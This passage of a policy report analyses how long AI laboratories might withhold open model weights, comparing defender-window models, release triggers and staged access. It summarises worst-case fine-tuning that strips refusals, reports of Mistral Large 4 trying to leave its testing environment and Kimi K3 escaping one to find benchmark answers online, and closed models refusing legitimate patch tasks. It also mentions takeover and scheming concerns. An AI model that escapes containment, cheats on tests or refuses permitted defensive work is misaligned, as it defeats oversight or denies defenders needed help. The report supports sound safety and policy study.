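| 4 months (s = 3) | 30 days | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 4 months (s = 3) | 90 days | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
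| 4 months (s = 3) | One year | 0.45 | 0.54 | Under 0.01 |

With a 30-day window, the defenders' chance is almost the same against slow and fast adversaries, because the model is usually released before either side has finished. With a one-year window, their chance is 0.70 against slow adversaries and 0.45 against fast ones. Waiting longer would barely help, since even an unlimited wait would give only 0.72 and 0.45.

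The useful length of a wait is therefore shorter when adversaries are faster. A window reaches 90% of its maximum chance of success after about eight months against the slower adversaries and about five months against the faster ones. Commey also proves that if the head start is the only benefit of waiting and every day of waiting has some drawback, the best window shrinks towards zero as adversaries speed up.

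Helping defenders work faster can do more than giving them more time. Suppose adversaries need four months on average and the laboratory has set a 90-day window. Extending the window to a year raises the defenders' chance from 0.34 to 0.45. Doubling the defenders' speed within the original 90 days raises it to 0.54. This is one reason to take seriously the call for adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*.

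### What the odds leave out

Commey's formula describes one representative deployment, so a chance of 0.42 does not mean that 42% of hospitals will have fixed their systems. The flaw-finding model would start thousands of deployments, some of them in organisations with no security staff, and an attacker can look for the ones that haven't finished. The formula also doesn't account for the value of success. A 30-day wait with a 0.18 chance of success might be worthwhile if it prevents a very damaging attack, while a one-year wait with a 0.70 chance might not be if it keeps a useful tool from millions of people.

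The formula also leaves out leaks by the chosen defenders and fixes that fail, both of which would lower the odds. Commey notes that it also leaves out substitutes that other defenders may find on their own during the window, which would raise the odds.

A constant rate also describes software fixes poorly. It assumes that an unfinished fix is as likely to be finished on the first day as on any other, even though someone has to write, test and install it. If deployment instead always took exactly 146 days, the average implied by Commey's rate, a 30-day or 90-day window would never work. A one-year window would work 68% of the time against the slower adversaries and 30% of the time against the faster ones. Real deployment times lie somewhere between these two cases, so the table's figures for short windows are probably too high.

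The adversaries' rate is just as uncertain. Four months is close to Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones, but Commey warns against using that lag as the adversaries' search time. An adversary who downloads a comparable model still needs the hardware and skill to run it, and may take longer than the lag. A well-funded adversary could also steal a model long before an open one catches up. Some of the lag may already have passed by the time the laboratory starts its own wait.

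### Why 1.72 years is not a recommendation

Commey also built a fuller model that weighs the head start along with the benefits of wide access, the harm from casual misuse, the losses from delay, and a one-time loss from publishing weights, which cannot be withdrawn afterward. With the starting values, the best policy was a defender window of 1.72 years followed by publication with safeguards. It scored −1.067, slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards at −1.112. Permanent controlled access scored −1.459 and publication with few restrictions −1.955.

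The defenders' head start can't explain such a long window, because with the same starting values their chance of finishing first is already 0.70 after a year and can never exceed 0.72. Waiting longer than that helps mainly by postponing misuse and a one-time, permanent loss, which Commey sets at 0.38 units. Casual misuse causes a loss of about 0.02 units a year during the window and 0.24 a year after publication. But waiting itself subtracts 0.10 units a year and halves the yearly benefits of access from 0.34 to 0.17. All of these values are assumed rather than estimated from real releases.

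Small changes to the inputs produce very different answers. Commey's starting value for opportunistic misuse is 0.62. At 0.20 the best window is usually zero, and at 1.10 it is two years, the longest Commey allowed. The 1.72-year result is also close to that limit. When adversaries find substitutes more than about twice as fast as defenders do, in some cases the best window is either a few days or nearly two years, and the two are almost equally good. A laboratory could not sensibly use such a result to set a release date.

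Commey's simulation has a similar weakness. A defender window came out best in 642 of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions, but in 118 of those its lead was less than 0.01 units, too little to mean much when the inputs are guesses.

The shares also depend on the range of values that Commey allowed. With wide ranges, controlled access nearly tied with safeguarded publication, but with narrow ranges it won only 7.7% of combinations. Minimally restricted publication won 10.6% with wide ranges and 0.5% with narrow ones.

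In the main simulation, the case for withholding depended more on casual misuse than on the speed of sophisticated adversaries. Controlled access came out ahead in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of adversary speeds to 12.9% in the fastest. A developer that wants to defend a long wait therefore has reason to estimate how many new attackers a public release would create, as well as how quickly a foreign intelligence service could find another model.

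Commey also tested what happens when people cannot use the weights as soon as they download them. A hospital might need months to buy hardware and train staff, while a criminal group might already have both. With everything else at its starting value, immediate safeguarded publication did better than a defender window only when defenders could start using the model sooner than sophisticated adversaries.

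### The release-timing game

Landolt and colleagues get a shorter window from a different kind of model, a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The laboratory moves first by choosing how many weeks to give the new AI model to defenders alone. A defender and an attacker then compete over a small number of software flaws for up to 48 weeks.

Each side attempts one step a week, and the quality of its AI model determines the chance that the attempt succeeds. An attacker with a working attack can use it every week, while the defender has more steps to complete before shipping a patch. The patch then takes nine weeks to reach every machine, a figure Landolt and colleagues took from an industry average of about 63 days to fix a flaw. The laboratory chooses the window that gives the defender the best result after subtracting a penalty for each week of delay.

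The estimated success rates show why a head start helps. If both sides use Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about seven weeks on average to build a working attack on a flaw, and the defender needs about ten to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Opus 4.6, the attack takes about twelve weeks, so the defender tends to finish first, although users still have to install the patch.

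For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best window was 24 weeks when the two sides competed over two flaws and 12 weeks when they competed over one. Landolt and colleagues then varied the success rates at random to reflect disagreement among the simulated experts who had estimated them. A defender window of some length was best in 80% to 95% of the trials, depending on which pair of models they compared.

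The results support having a window much more strongly than they support any particular length. For the step from OpenAI's GPT-4o to its o4-mini, the median length was 25 weeks, but the middle 80% of trials ran from 8 to 36 weeks. For the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the median was 11 weeks and the range was 2 to 15.

The length also depends on the assumed cost of waiting. Landolt and colleagues set the cost of each week's delay at 5% of the damage an attack does in a week when nobody has installed the patch. They had no public data for this figure, and chose it from the range in which the laboratory faces a real trade-off. A higher cost gives a shorter delay. They describe their result as identifying a strategy, not a precise duration, which seems the right way to read it.

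The most important difference from Commey's model is that the attacker in this game can't get the new model before the window ends, because the game includes neither theft nor rival releases. If a comparable open model appeared after four months, defenders would lose their advantage with more than six weeks of the 168-day window left. A developer using the game to set a release date would need to shorten the window to allow for comparable models.

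However, attackers in the game can work backwards from a shipped patch to find the flaw it fixes, a danger that Commey leaves out. In the simulation, they used this route for up to 21% of their attacks when there was one flaw and up to 54% when there were two. The route disappeared when patches reached every machine within about 16 days. A defender window can therefore protect fast organisations but expose slow ones, because attackers can learn from each patch released during it.

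Faster defence is valuable in both models. Of the attacker and defender skills that Landolt and colleagues tested, the speed of writing and testing patches had the largest effect on how often attacks succeeded.

They also warn that a laboratory may choose a shorter window than would be best for society, because it weighs its own costs of delay. Arora, Telang and Xu found a related problem with software makers, which take too long to release patches. Both problems give an outside body a reason to set the length of the wait, though that body would still need to know how fast defenders work. A laboratory that earns money from hosted access might instead wait too long.

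### The cost of leaving the public behind

In both models, a long wait mainly delays useful access. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 blog post, warns that delays can also leave the public unprepared for what AI can do. The writer worries most about an AI system seizing power, either for its own goals or on behalf of a few people.

A company can use its newest model internally to help build the next one. If the internal model has harmful goals, it may pass them on to its successor. The writer thinks that by the time the company is deciding whether to release a successor capable of taking over, it will probably be too late to stop that system, because it might appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. Delaying the public release would do nothing about the earlier internal use, and would leave outside researchers, officials and voters knowing less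 about what was coming.

The writer therefore advises against delaying public release unless developers also slow development and internal use. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. The writer did not think the model posed a significant risk of global catastrophe, and tentatively believed Anthropic should have released it soon after training. The writer did not consider giving it to selected partners through Project Glasswing enough, because a limited release misses most of the benefits of a public one.

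The writer accepts that delay has some advantages. Public release lets rivals use a model to speed up their own AI research, which may be the strongest argument against release. Delaying the first models that carry a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk in the short term. The effect is less clear over one to five years, and the writer expects delay to do more harm than good after that. A long gap that suddenly closes would be especially dangerous, because people would face a large jump in capability with little experience of the steps in between.

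This objection is strongest against a period in which only chosen defenders can use a model. It is much weaker against a closed deployment period, because people would still learn what the model can do, and journalists and researchers could test it. A laboratory could meet much of the objection by keeping the defender window short and offering hosted access for the rest of the wait.

That would give up some of the protection in the game by Landolt and colleagues, because attackers could use the hosted model too. How to divide the wait depends on which danger seems more urgent. People who mainly fear attacks on hospitals next month have reason to keep attackers away from the model for longer, while those who mainly fear losing control of AI over the next few years have reason to let the public see it sooner. The answer may also differ by subject. The writer thinks biological weapons are harder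 to defend against than hacking, but that a hosted model can refuse dangerous biology requests with less harm to defenders.

Defenders can also gain time without anyone holding back a model. Toner starts the "adaptation buffer" when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, which may be well before a model has it, so better forecasts would lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier. Toner gives the example of trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biological weapons, and thinks the results already justified starting work on defences against known pathogens.

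Toner also warns that the buffer may still be too short. Several threats could arrive at once, or hospitals and power companies could find their systems much harder to fix than expected. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already available for download much better at hacking. Delaying the next model would not help then, because attackers would already have the weights.

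## Deciding which models must wait

Most new open models add little danger, and making all of them wait would delay access for hospitals and small firms for little benefit. A waiting rule therefore needs a trigger, which is a test result or other fact that determines whether a model must wait. The main candidates are the amount of computing used in training, general benchmark scores, tests of dangerous skills, and comparisons with the best open model or with the best model of any kind.

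Different triggers can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. Suppose the laboratory with the flaw-finding model applies all five triggers, with thresholds invented for this example. Its hacking test has 20 simulated break-ins, of which the best open model completes 12 and the best closed model 18.

| Trigger | The model must wait if | The laboratory's model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
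| Training compute | It took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train | 4 × 10²⁵ | Publish |
| General benchmark score | It scores at least 150 on a general index | 146 | Publish |
| Dangerous-skill test | It completes at least 10 of the 20 break-ins | 14 | Wait |
| Best open model | It completes at least 3 more break-ins than the best open model | 2 more | Publish |
| Best model of any kind | It completes more break-ins than every other model | 4 fewer than the best | Publish |

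The hacking test and the comparison with the best open model use the same 14 break-ins but lead to different conclusions about whether the model must wait. The model could help a criminal get into a hospital's network, but the criminal can already download one that is nearly as good. Choosing a trigger for the waiting period means deciding which of those facts matters more.

### Training compute

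Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, so under a compute threshold they know early whether to plan for a wait. A threshold also avoids the need to agree on what counts as dangerous. Outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word for the figure or estimate it from the model's size and the hardware. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold to pick out models that face extra duties.

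Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Özcan and colleagues noted that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others, and that larger models are often more capable. Size can separate a tiny model from a huge one, but it is much less useful for ranking models of similar size. Moonshot, for example, removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. A compute threshold would presumably have treated the two versions alike, though nobody outside Moonshot has verified the scores.

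A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to get the same skill from less computing, the trend Toner describes. A threshold that caught every dangerous model one year could miss smaller models with the same abilities two years later. Compute therefore works better as an easy way to decide which models need proper tests than as a reason to withhold one.

### General benchmark scores

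General benchmarks test a model on subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. The developer can run them before release, and outsiders can check the scores once they have hosted access. High scores attract customers, so few developers would deliberately score low to avoid a wait.

Models with equal general ability can differ in dangerous skills. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, but matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on hacking. GLM-5.2 would therefore count as about six months behind the closed models under a rule based on general scores, but about four months behind under a rule based on hacking.

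A developer can make the difference larger. Moonshot tried to reduce K3.1 Pro's hacking skill while keeping its general coding ability. Another developer could instead train a mediocre general model intensively on software flaws. The laboratory's model might have been trained this way, in which case its score of 146 would be a poor guide to how much harm it could do to a hospital.

### Tests of dangerous skills

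Testers can also measure the dangerous skill itself. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes three ways to do this. Automated tests give the model questions or tasks, such as 322 questions virologists wrote about practical laboratory problems. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. In an uplift trial, researchers compare people who can use a model with people who can't. In one published in March 2026, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices who could only search the internet.

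Developers can run all of these before release, and so can government institutes if the developer gives them access. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but the results of uplift trials and red-teaming depend heavily on whom the researchers recruit, how much time they allow and which tasks they choose.

It is a mistake to test only the version of an open model that the developer intends to publish, because attackers can remove its refusals. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, testers retrain the model before release, removing its refusals and raising its dangerous skills as far as they can, to see what an attacker could end up with.

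### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind, which OpenAI researchers ran on the larger of the company's two gpt-oss models before it published the weights in August 2025. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build an equally good model from scratch.

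Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. They began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests. It almost stopped refusing, and its general science scores stayed about the same.

They then tried to raise its skills in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it public and internal question sets. They also had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert mistakes into laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments) and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. The model could type commands and browse the web, except for sites that contained the solutions.

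The retraining made a substantial difference in biology. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and trailed it on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open R1 model with a web browser.

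The retraining did little to improve hacking ability. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and browsing helped in only 4% of cases. Wallace and colleagues also tried other methods, such as letting the model choose among several next steps, but none added more than four percentage points.

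Most of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up too soon. A later model could be better at hacking because it is better at long tasks, even if nobody trained it to hack. A jump in general benchmark scores is a good reason to run the more specific tests again.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company considered in deciding on release: whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach "High" capability under OpenAI's safety policy, and whether release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area tested. On most of the biology tests, another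 open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated what gpt-oss added. That makes their conclusion of a small marginal risk more convincing, but other limits weaken it. Their training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The tools they gave the model were also basic, so an attacker with better data or tools might have got more out of it. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

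### Later tests of stronger open models

The gpt-oss results cover the open models of mid-2025. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, though behind the leading American ones. Eight months later, its successor, Kimi K3, could do things on simulated networks that no model in OpenAI's study had come close to doing.

Britain's AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in July 2026. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network. Its safeguards never stopped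 it from attempting an attack.

They also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and has to build a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code on the target's machine. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

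Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of trigger matters. It was clearly better at hacking than the best earlier open model, so a rule based on that comparison would probably have made it wait. But it was far behind the best closed models, so a rule based on the best model of any kind would have let Moonshot release it without waiting.

The institutes called their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. The institutes did not report trying to retrain Kimi K3 for hacking, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. They published on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so hospitals would have had almost no time to act on a bad result.

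### Comparison with the best open model

Comparing a new model with the best open one is the most direct way to estimate its marginal risk. Testers can do this before release, and outsiders can check the baseline because anyone can download the open model.

The comparison is fair only if the testers treat both models alike. Retraining only the new model exaggerates the danger that the release adds, while giving the old model better tools understates it. Developers also have to agree on what attackers can already do. Zhang points out that two laboratories can appear to measure the same marginal risk but use different baselines, because one assumes a novice attacker and the other an expert.

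Models with equal scores can also differ in how many people can run them. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3. If the laboratory's model had the same skills but fitted on one specialised chip, it would add nothing by the usual comparison, yet many more people could use those skills. Wallace and colleagues list the ease of running and retraining a model among the factors their test scores left out.

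The most serious weakness is that small steps add up. In the invented example, a model must wait if it completes at least three more break-ins than the best open model. Suppose the best open model once completed 4. Developers then released models that completed 6, 8, 10 and 12, and the laboratory now has one that completes 14. None of these models has to wait, because each completes only two more break-ins than the one before. Yet together the earlier releases have tripled the number of break-ins that anyone with a downloaded model can complete, from 4 to 12, and the laboratory's model would raise it to 14.

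Wallace and colleagues warned of this problem and said developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. The laboratory would then set a ceiling, such as 10 break-ins, and treat any model that reaches it as dangerous, whatever else is available. That ceiling would have stopped the release of the model that completed 10 break-ins and of the later models.

### When equals are already downloadable

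One objection is that a ceiling achieves little once other developers have released models above it. If criminals can already download a model that completes 14 break-ins, making the laboratory wait would not protect hospitals and would deny them a model they might prefer for defence.

Tests from late 2026 somewhat support this reply. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian article based on reporting by WIRED, reports that the evaluation company Vals had models break into two simulated company networks. A downloadable DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved users can access, met about 81%. On the harder network, where the models had to get from one company's systems into another's, DeepSeek met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's model met 27. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek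 and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

In another test, open models did as well as closed ones or better. A Security, an Israeli firm, had seven models search web applications for flaws that it had planted. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, the same as the best closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the closed models were ordinary commercial ones, not the restricted models that companies keep for approved defenders. All the models also worked inside A Security's own system of four cooperating agents, which may have narrowed the differences between the models.

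Whether an equally capable model is available depends on the skill. Finding a planted flaw in a web application is different from taking over a browser. On ExploitBench, even Kimi K3 failed at the hardest part. If the laboratory's model could do that part, a rival that matched it only at finding web flaws would be no substitute.

The reply also can't justify publishing the first model at a new level of capability, because criminals would have no equal to download. A rule could therefore impose the wait only on models that reach the ceiling and are meaningfully more capable than those people can already download. This would delay the first laboratory to pass the ceiling by a wide margin, but not laboratories that merely match an existing model.

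That rule would still allow small steps above the ceiling. It could prevent them by measuring progress from a fixed starting point, such as the first open model to complete 10 break-ins, instead of from the latest release. The laboratory's model, which completes 14, would then be four ahead and would have to wait. However, a model that completes 12 is already public, so the wait would only keep criminals from the other two break-ins.

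### Comparison with the best model of any kind

The most permissive trigger applies only to a model that would beat every other model, including closed ones. Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would extend what it calls "the absolute frontier" of cyber capability.

A developer may find it hard to check before release how its model compares with other developers' models. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted some of their strongest hacking models to selected partners, so a rival often has to rely on published scores, which may come from different tests. Closed laboratories may also have stronger models that they haven't announced.

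This trigger also loosens whenever a closed laboratory makes progress. When Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became much better at hacking in April 2026, an open developer following this rule could publish much more dangerous models than it could have in March, even though hospitals were no better defended.

The case for comparing a new open model with closed models depends on how easily attackers can misuse the closed ones. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse biology requests, which represented the most an attacker could get from the hosted model by tricking it or by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. If attackers can get nearly everything they want from hosted models, publishing an equally capable open model gives them little more. If monitoring and account bans stop most attackers, the best existing open model is the fairer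 baseline. Providers catch some misuse, but nobody knows how much they miss.

### Stating who the misuser is

The same test result can be alarming if one kind of attacker uses the model and unimportant if another does, so developers have to define each trigger for a particular kind of attacker. Zhang examined the published safety policies of twelve developers in April 2026. Magic described a hypothetical hacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not published any such description, although they have the least control over their models after release.

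Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six characteristics:

- skill with AI
- knowledge of the dangerous subject
- size and organisation of the group
- equipment and facilities
- money
- time

Zhang gives two examples of attackers. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate working alone over several months, with a shared university laboratory, less than $1,000 and little experience with AI. This person already knows the biology, so testers should check whether the model helps a trained biologist plan and organise the work. The other is a gang of five criminals with rented infrastructure, between $50,000 and $1 million, good AI skills and up to a week. They know little about their targets, so testers should check whether the model supplies that knowledge over several sessions. A model might pass either test and fail the other, and a rule that referred only to "moderately capable" attackers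 would not specify which test to use.

The description also determines how many attempts testers should allow. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten tries. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and about a 90% chance in 22. But one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A group practising on its own copy of some software can fail many times, but a gang attacking a live hospital network may not be able to, because each failure could alert the defenders.

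Wallace and colleagues made a similar point about gpt-oss. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them, which might be feasible for a rich attacker searching public code for flaws but would deter someone trying to stay hidden.

OpenAI's biology test assumed an attacker with expert skills and a budget in the millions, although the High threshold concerns novices. Wallace and colleagues treated the result as an upper bound on the help a novice could get. This makes sense for an open model, because one person can retrain it and another can misuse it. Anyone can already download versions of open models from which others have removed the refusals.

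Zhang suggests that developers describe the attackers they have in mind before they test, and that outside auditors check whether the tests match that description. This would make results easier to compare. But Zhang's levels for attackers' money and time come partly from records of terrorist plots, and may not fit attackers who use AI. Zhang also leaves open how much risk is acceptable, which has to be decided before any threshold can be set.

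### Missed skills, false alarms and old thresholds

Tests miss things because testers have limited time and methods. Zhang cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic admitted that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its Opus 4.6 model would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

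A laboratory can allow for skills missed in testing by setting its threshold below the level it considers dangerous. The gpt-oss study suggests that this margin should differ by subject, because retraining raised some biology scores a great deal but barely raised hacking scores. That difference may not last as models get better at long tasks.

A lower threshold also holds back more harmless models. Chance alone can cause false alarms and missed dangers. If the laboratory's model has a 70% chance of completing each break-in, it will complete 14 of 20 on average, but in more than one run in five it will complete at least three more or fewer than that. A rule that depends on a difference of three break-ins therefore needs many more than 20 tasks, or repeated runs. Kimi K3's overall hacking score had an unusually wide margin of error because it came from a single benchmark.

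False alarms are harder to avoid when a skill is useful to both attackers and defenders. A hospital's security team wants a model that finds flaws, and any test of that ability will flag the model as dangerous. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, acknowledged that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that the companies argued defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. A short wait would do less harm than a ban, and a rule can tolerate more false alarms if the wait is shorter.

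Thresholds based on rival models can go out of date within weeks. Wallace and colleagues did not compare gpt-oss with two rival open models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, on the SecureBio tests, because both came out after the analysis was complete. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model at hacking in June 2026, but Kimi K3 overtook it in July. If a rule named a particular rival, testers would soon be comparing new models with an old one, so they should choose the baseline again shortly before each release.

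Tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI now has 96 short hacking tasks but used only 70 for its comparison of open and closed models, because it had to compare new models with older ones. A rule needs some tests that stay the same, to measure progress, and harder ones that can still distinguish the strongest models.

A threshold may also need to rise. If hospitals and software firms had fixed most of the flaws that a model completing 14 break-ins could exploit, publishing such a model would be much less dangerous. A laboratory that kept its threshold at 10 would be withholding models because of a danger that had largely passed.

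## What to do during the closed period

A laboratory that holds back a model's weights needs a plan for using the time. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published after the company released two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, describes one. Under the plan, the developer widens access in stages, choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. The stages do not automatically end in publication of the weights, and they have to move fast enough that what defenders learn is still useful when better models arrive.

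The laboratory with the flaw-finding model has seven steps to complete, some of which can overlap. The first is to protect the model file, a step Thinking Machines does not discuss. Thinking Machines lists public access last, after vetted people have retrained the model and studied its internals. That order suits a dangerous model because the laboratory learns the worst the model can do while few people can use it. A laboratory with a milder model could open it to the public earlier.

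### Step 1: Secure the weights

A waiting period achieves little if somebody steals the model's weights in the first week. Before giving outsiders any access, the laboratory should find out which employees, contractors and machines can copy the weights, and shorten that list. Mistral served the preview of its Large 4 model from its own data centres in Europe, which presumably gave fewer people access to the weights. In *Beyond Release*, a study of what people need to use a released model, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) warn that hosted access also carries risks, since outsiders can steal users' access keys and use the interface to extract information about the model.

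A model that is good at hacking may also get past the barriers around it. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that the company had prevented it, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did get out of a test environment, to find a benchmark's answers online. Looking up answers is very different from copying weights, but the laboratory should still run its tests on machines that can't reach the stored weights.

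If the laboratory finds an unexplained copy of the weights, or the model escapes, it should not widen access until it knows what happened. If it finds that criminals are already sharing the weights, the case for waiting is weaker, because further delay would mainly keep the model from legitimate users such as hospitals.

### Step 2: Give early access to defenders and outside testers

During the closed period, selected defenders use the model to search their own systems for flaws, as they did in Project Glasswing, which Thinking Machines cites as a precedent. The laboratory learns how long they take to install fixes, which Commey had to assume when calculating the odds of a defender window. It should choose firms whose software many hospitals run, since few hospitals have the staff to do this work themselves.

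Outside testers look for dangers the developer has missed. For Inkling, Thinking Machines gave early access to four organisations:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the company's written rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to get dangerous help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
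- Apollo Research looked for behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control, such as scheming, sabotage or awareness of being tested.

Of these testers, only FAR.AI covered hacking, and it also covered weapons. Spreading the testing this way made sense for a general model like Inkling, but the laboratory with the flaw-finding model should spend most of its outside testing on the skill that prompted the waiting period.

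Testers also need a model close to the one people will download. During its preview, Mistral gave security companies, vetted partners and state authorities the same Large 4 model with less moderation and expanded hacking abilities. Testers who see only the guarded version mostly measure its safeguards. But the less guarded version would also do more harm if stolen, and a criminal could get access to it by stealing one partner's password.

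The laboratory should not proceed while testers keep finding dangerous skills that its own tests missed, or while its chosen defenders haven't fixed serious flaws they know about. It should also pause if the testers ran out of time, as the British and American institutes nearly did with Kimi K3.

### Step 3: Widen to monitored hosted use

The public can now use the model on the laboratory's servers. Besides monitoring and blocking users, the laboratory can limit how many requests each one sends and check who they are, as Solaiman and colleagues point out. It also sees what people try to do with the model, including misuse that no tester thought of. However, an easy interface attracts malicious people with little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues note that people used early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard to generate malicious code.

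Filters that are too strict get in defenders' way. In one test, a model must reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then patch it. Mistral reported that Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral has an interest in this comparison, but repairing software often does start with proving that a flaw is real. Users of a hosted model can also suddenly lose access to it. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

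The same article reports that Mistral adjusts its safeguards using data from live monitoring. But request filters don't carry over to downloaded copies, as Mistral warns its customers, so a laboratory that spends three months improving them doesn't make the open release any safer. To prepare for that release, it has to use what it learns to change the model itself or to help defenders. For example, if users keep asking for a new kind of attack on hospital booking systems, the laboratory can warn the companies that make those systems.

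If the laboratory learns of serious misuse only from a victim or the police, its monitoring is missing things, and it should narrow access until it knows why. Attacks that succeed despite the filters are also a reason to stop.

### Step 4: Allow hosted fine-tuning

In hosted fine-tuning, customers retrain the model while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Thinking Machines sells one such service, Tinker, which lets customers supply their own data and control the training. The company places it between ordinary hosted access and open weights. Customers get most of the benefits of openness, and misusers can get further than they could with prompts alone, but the provider can still monitor use and cut off access.

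Fine-tuning lets defenders build tools they couldn't get from prompting. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into a set of models that check text against a written safety policy. In both cases, the weights or a fine-tuning service were already available. Hosted fine-tuning would let defenders start similar work on a model still in its waiting period.

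During the closed period, the laboratory can let customers fine-tune the model to learn how far its dangerous skills rise when other people train it with other data. The laboratory's own worst-case fine-tuning test uses only the data and methods its staff thought of. However, a customer could train away the model's refusals and use the result to attack someone. To reduce this risk, Thinking Machines would begin with vetted defenders, and the laboratory could test each retrained version for hacking skill before letting the customer use it.

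If a customer's version completes far more simulated break-ins than the laboratory's own worst-case version did, the laboratory has underestimated what attackers could do with the weights. It should repeat its test with the customer's methods before it widens access again.

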